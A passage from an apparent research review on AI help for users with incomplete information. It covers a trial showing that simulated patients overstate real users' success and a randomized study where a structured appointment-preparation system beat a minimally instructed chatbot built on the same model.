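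The trial gives a reason to be careful with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their performance on a scenario also did not predict how well people did on it. *LHAW*, *CAR-bench* and the experiments on split instructions all rely on simulated users, so real users might get less help from the same models.

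A model can fill in an incomplete account by interviewing the user, as doctors do with patients. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that Google built on the same model. One was a chatbot with minimal instructions. The other helped people prepare for a medical appointment by following a set procedure that included gathering clinical context, drawing up questions for the doctor and writing a summary. In 866 conversations with 802 adults in the United States, participants rated the second system significantly higher, as did clinicians who didn't know which system they were rating.

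Because the underlying model was the same, the improvement must have come from the instructions and procedure around it. But the study doesn't separate the effect of gathering context from the effects of the other steps. It also measured how well people were prepared for an appointment, not whether they identified their condition or sought the right care. The clinicians' ratings didn't correlate significantly with the participants' own, so a doctor wouldn't necessarily rate highly a conversation that seemed helpful to a patient.
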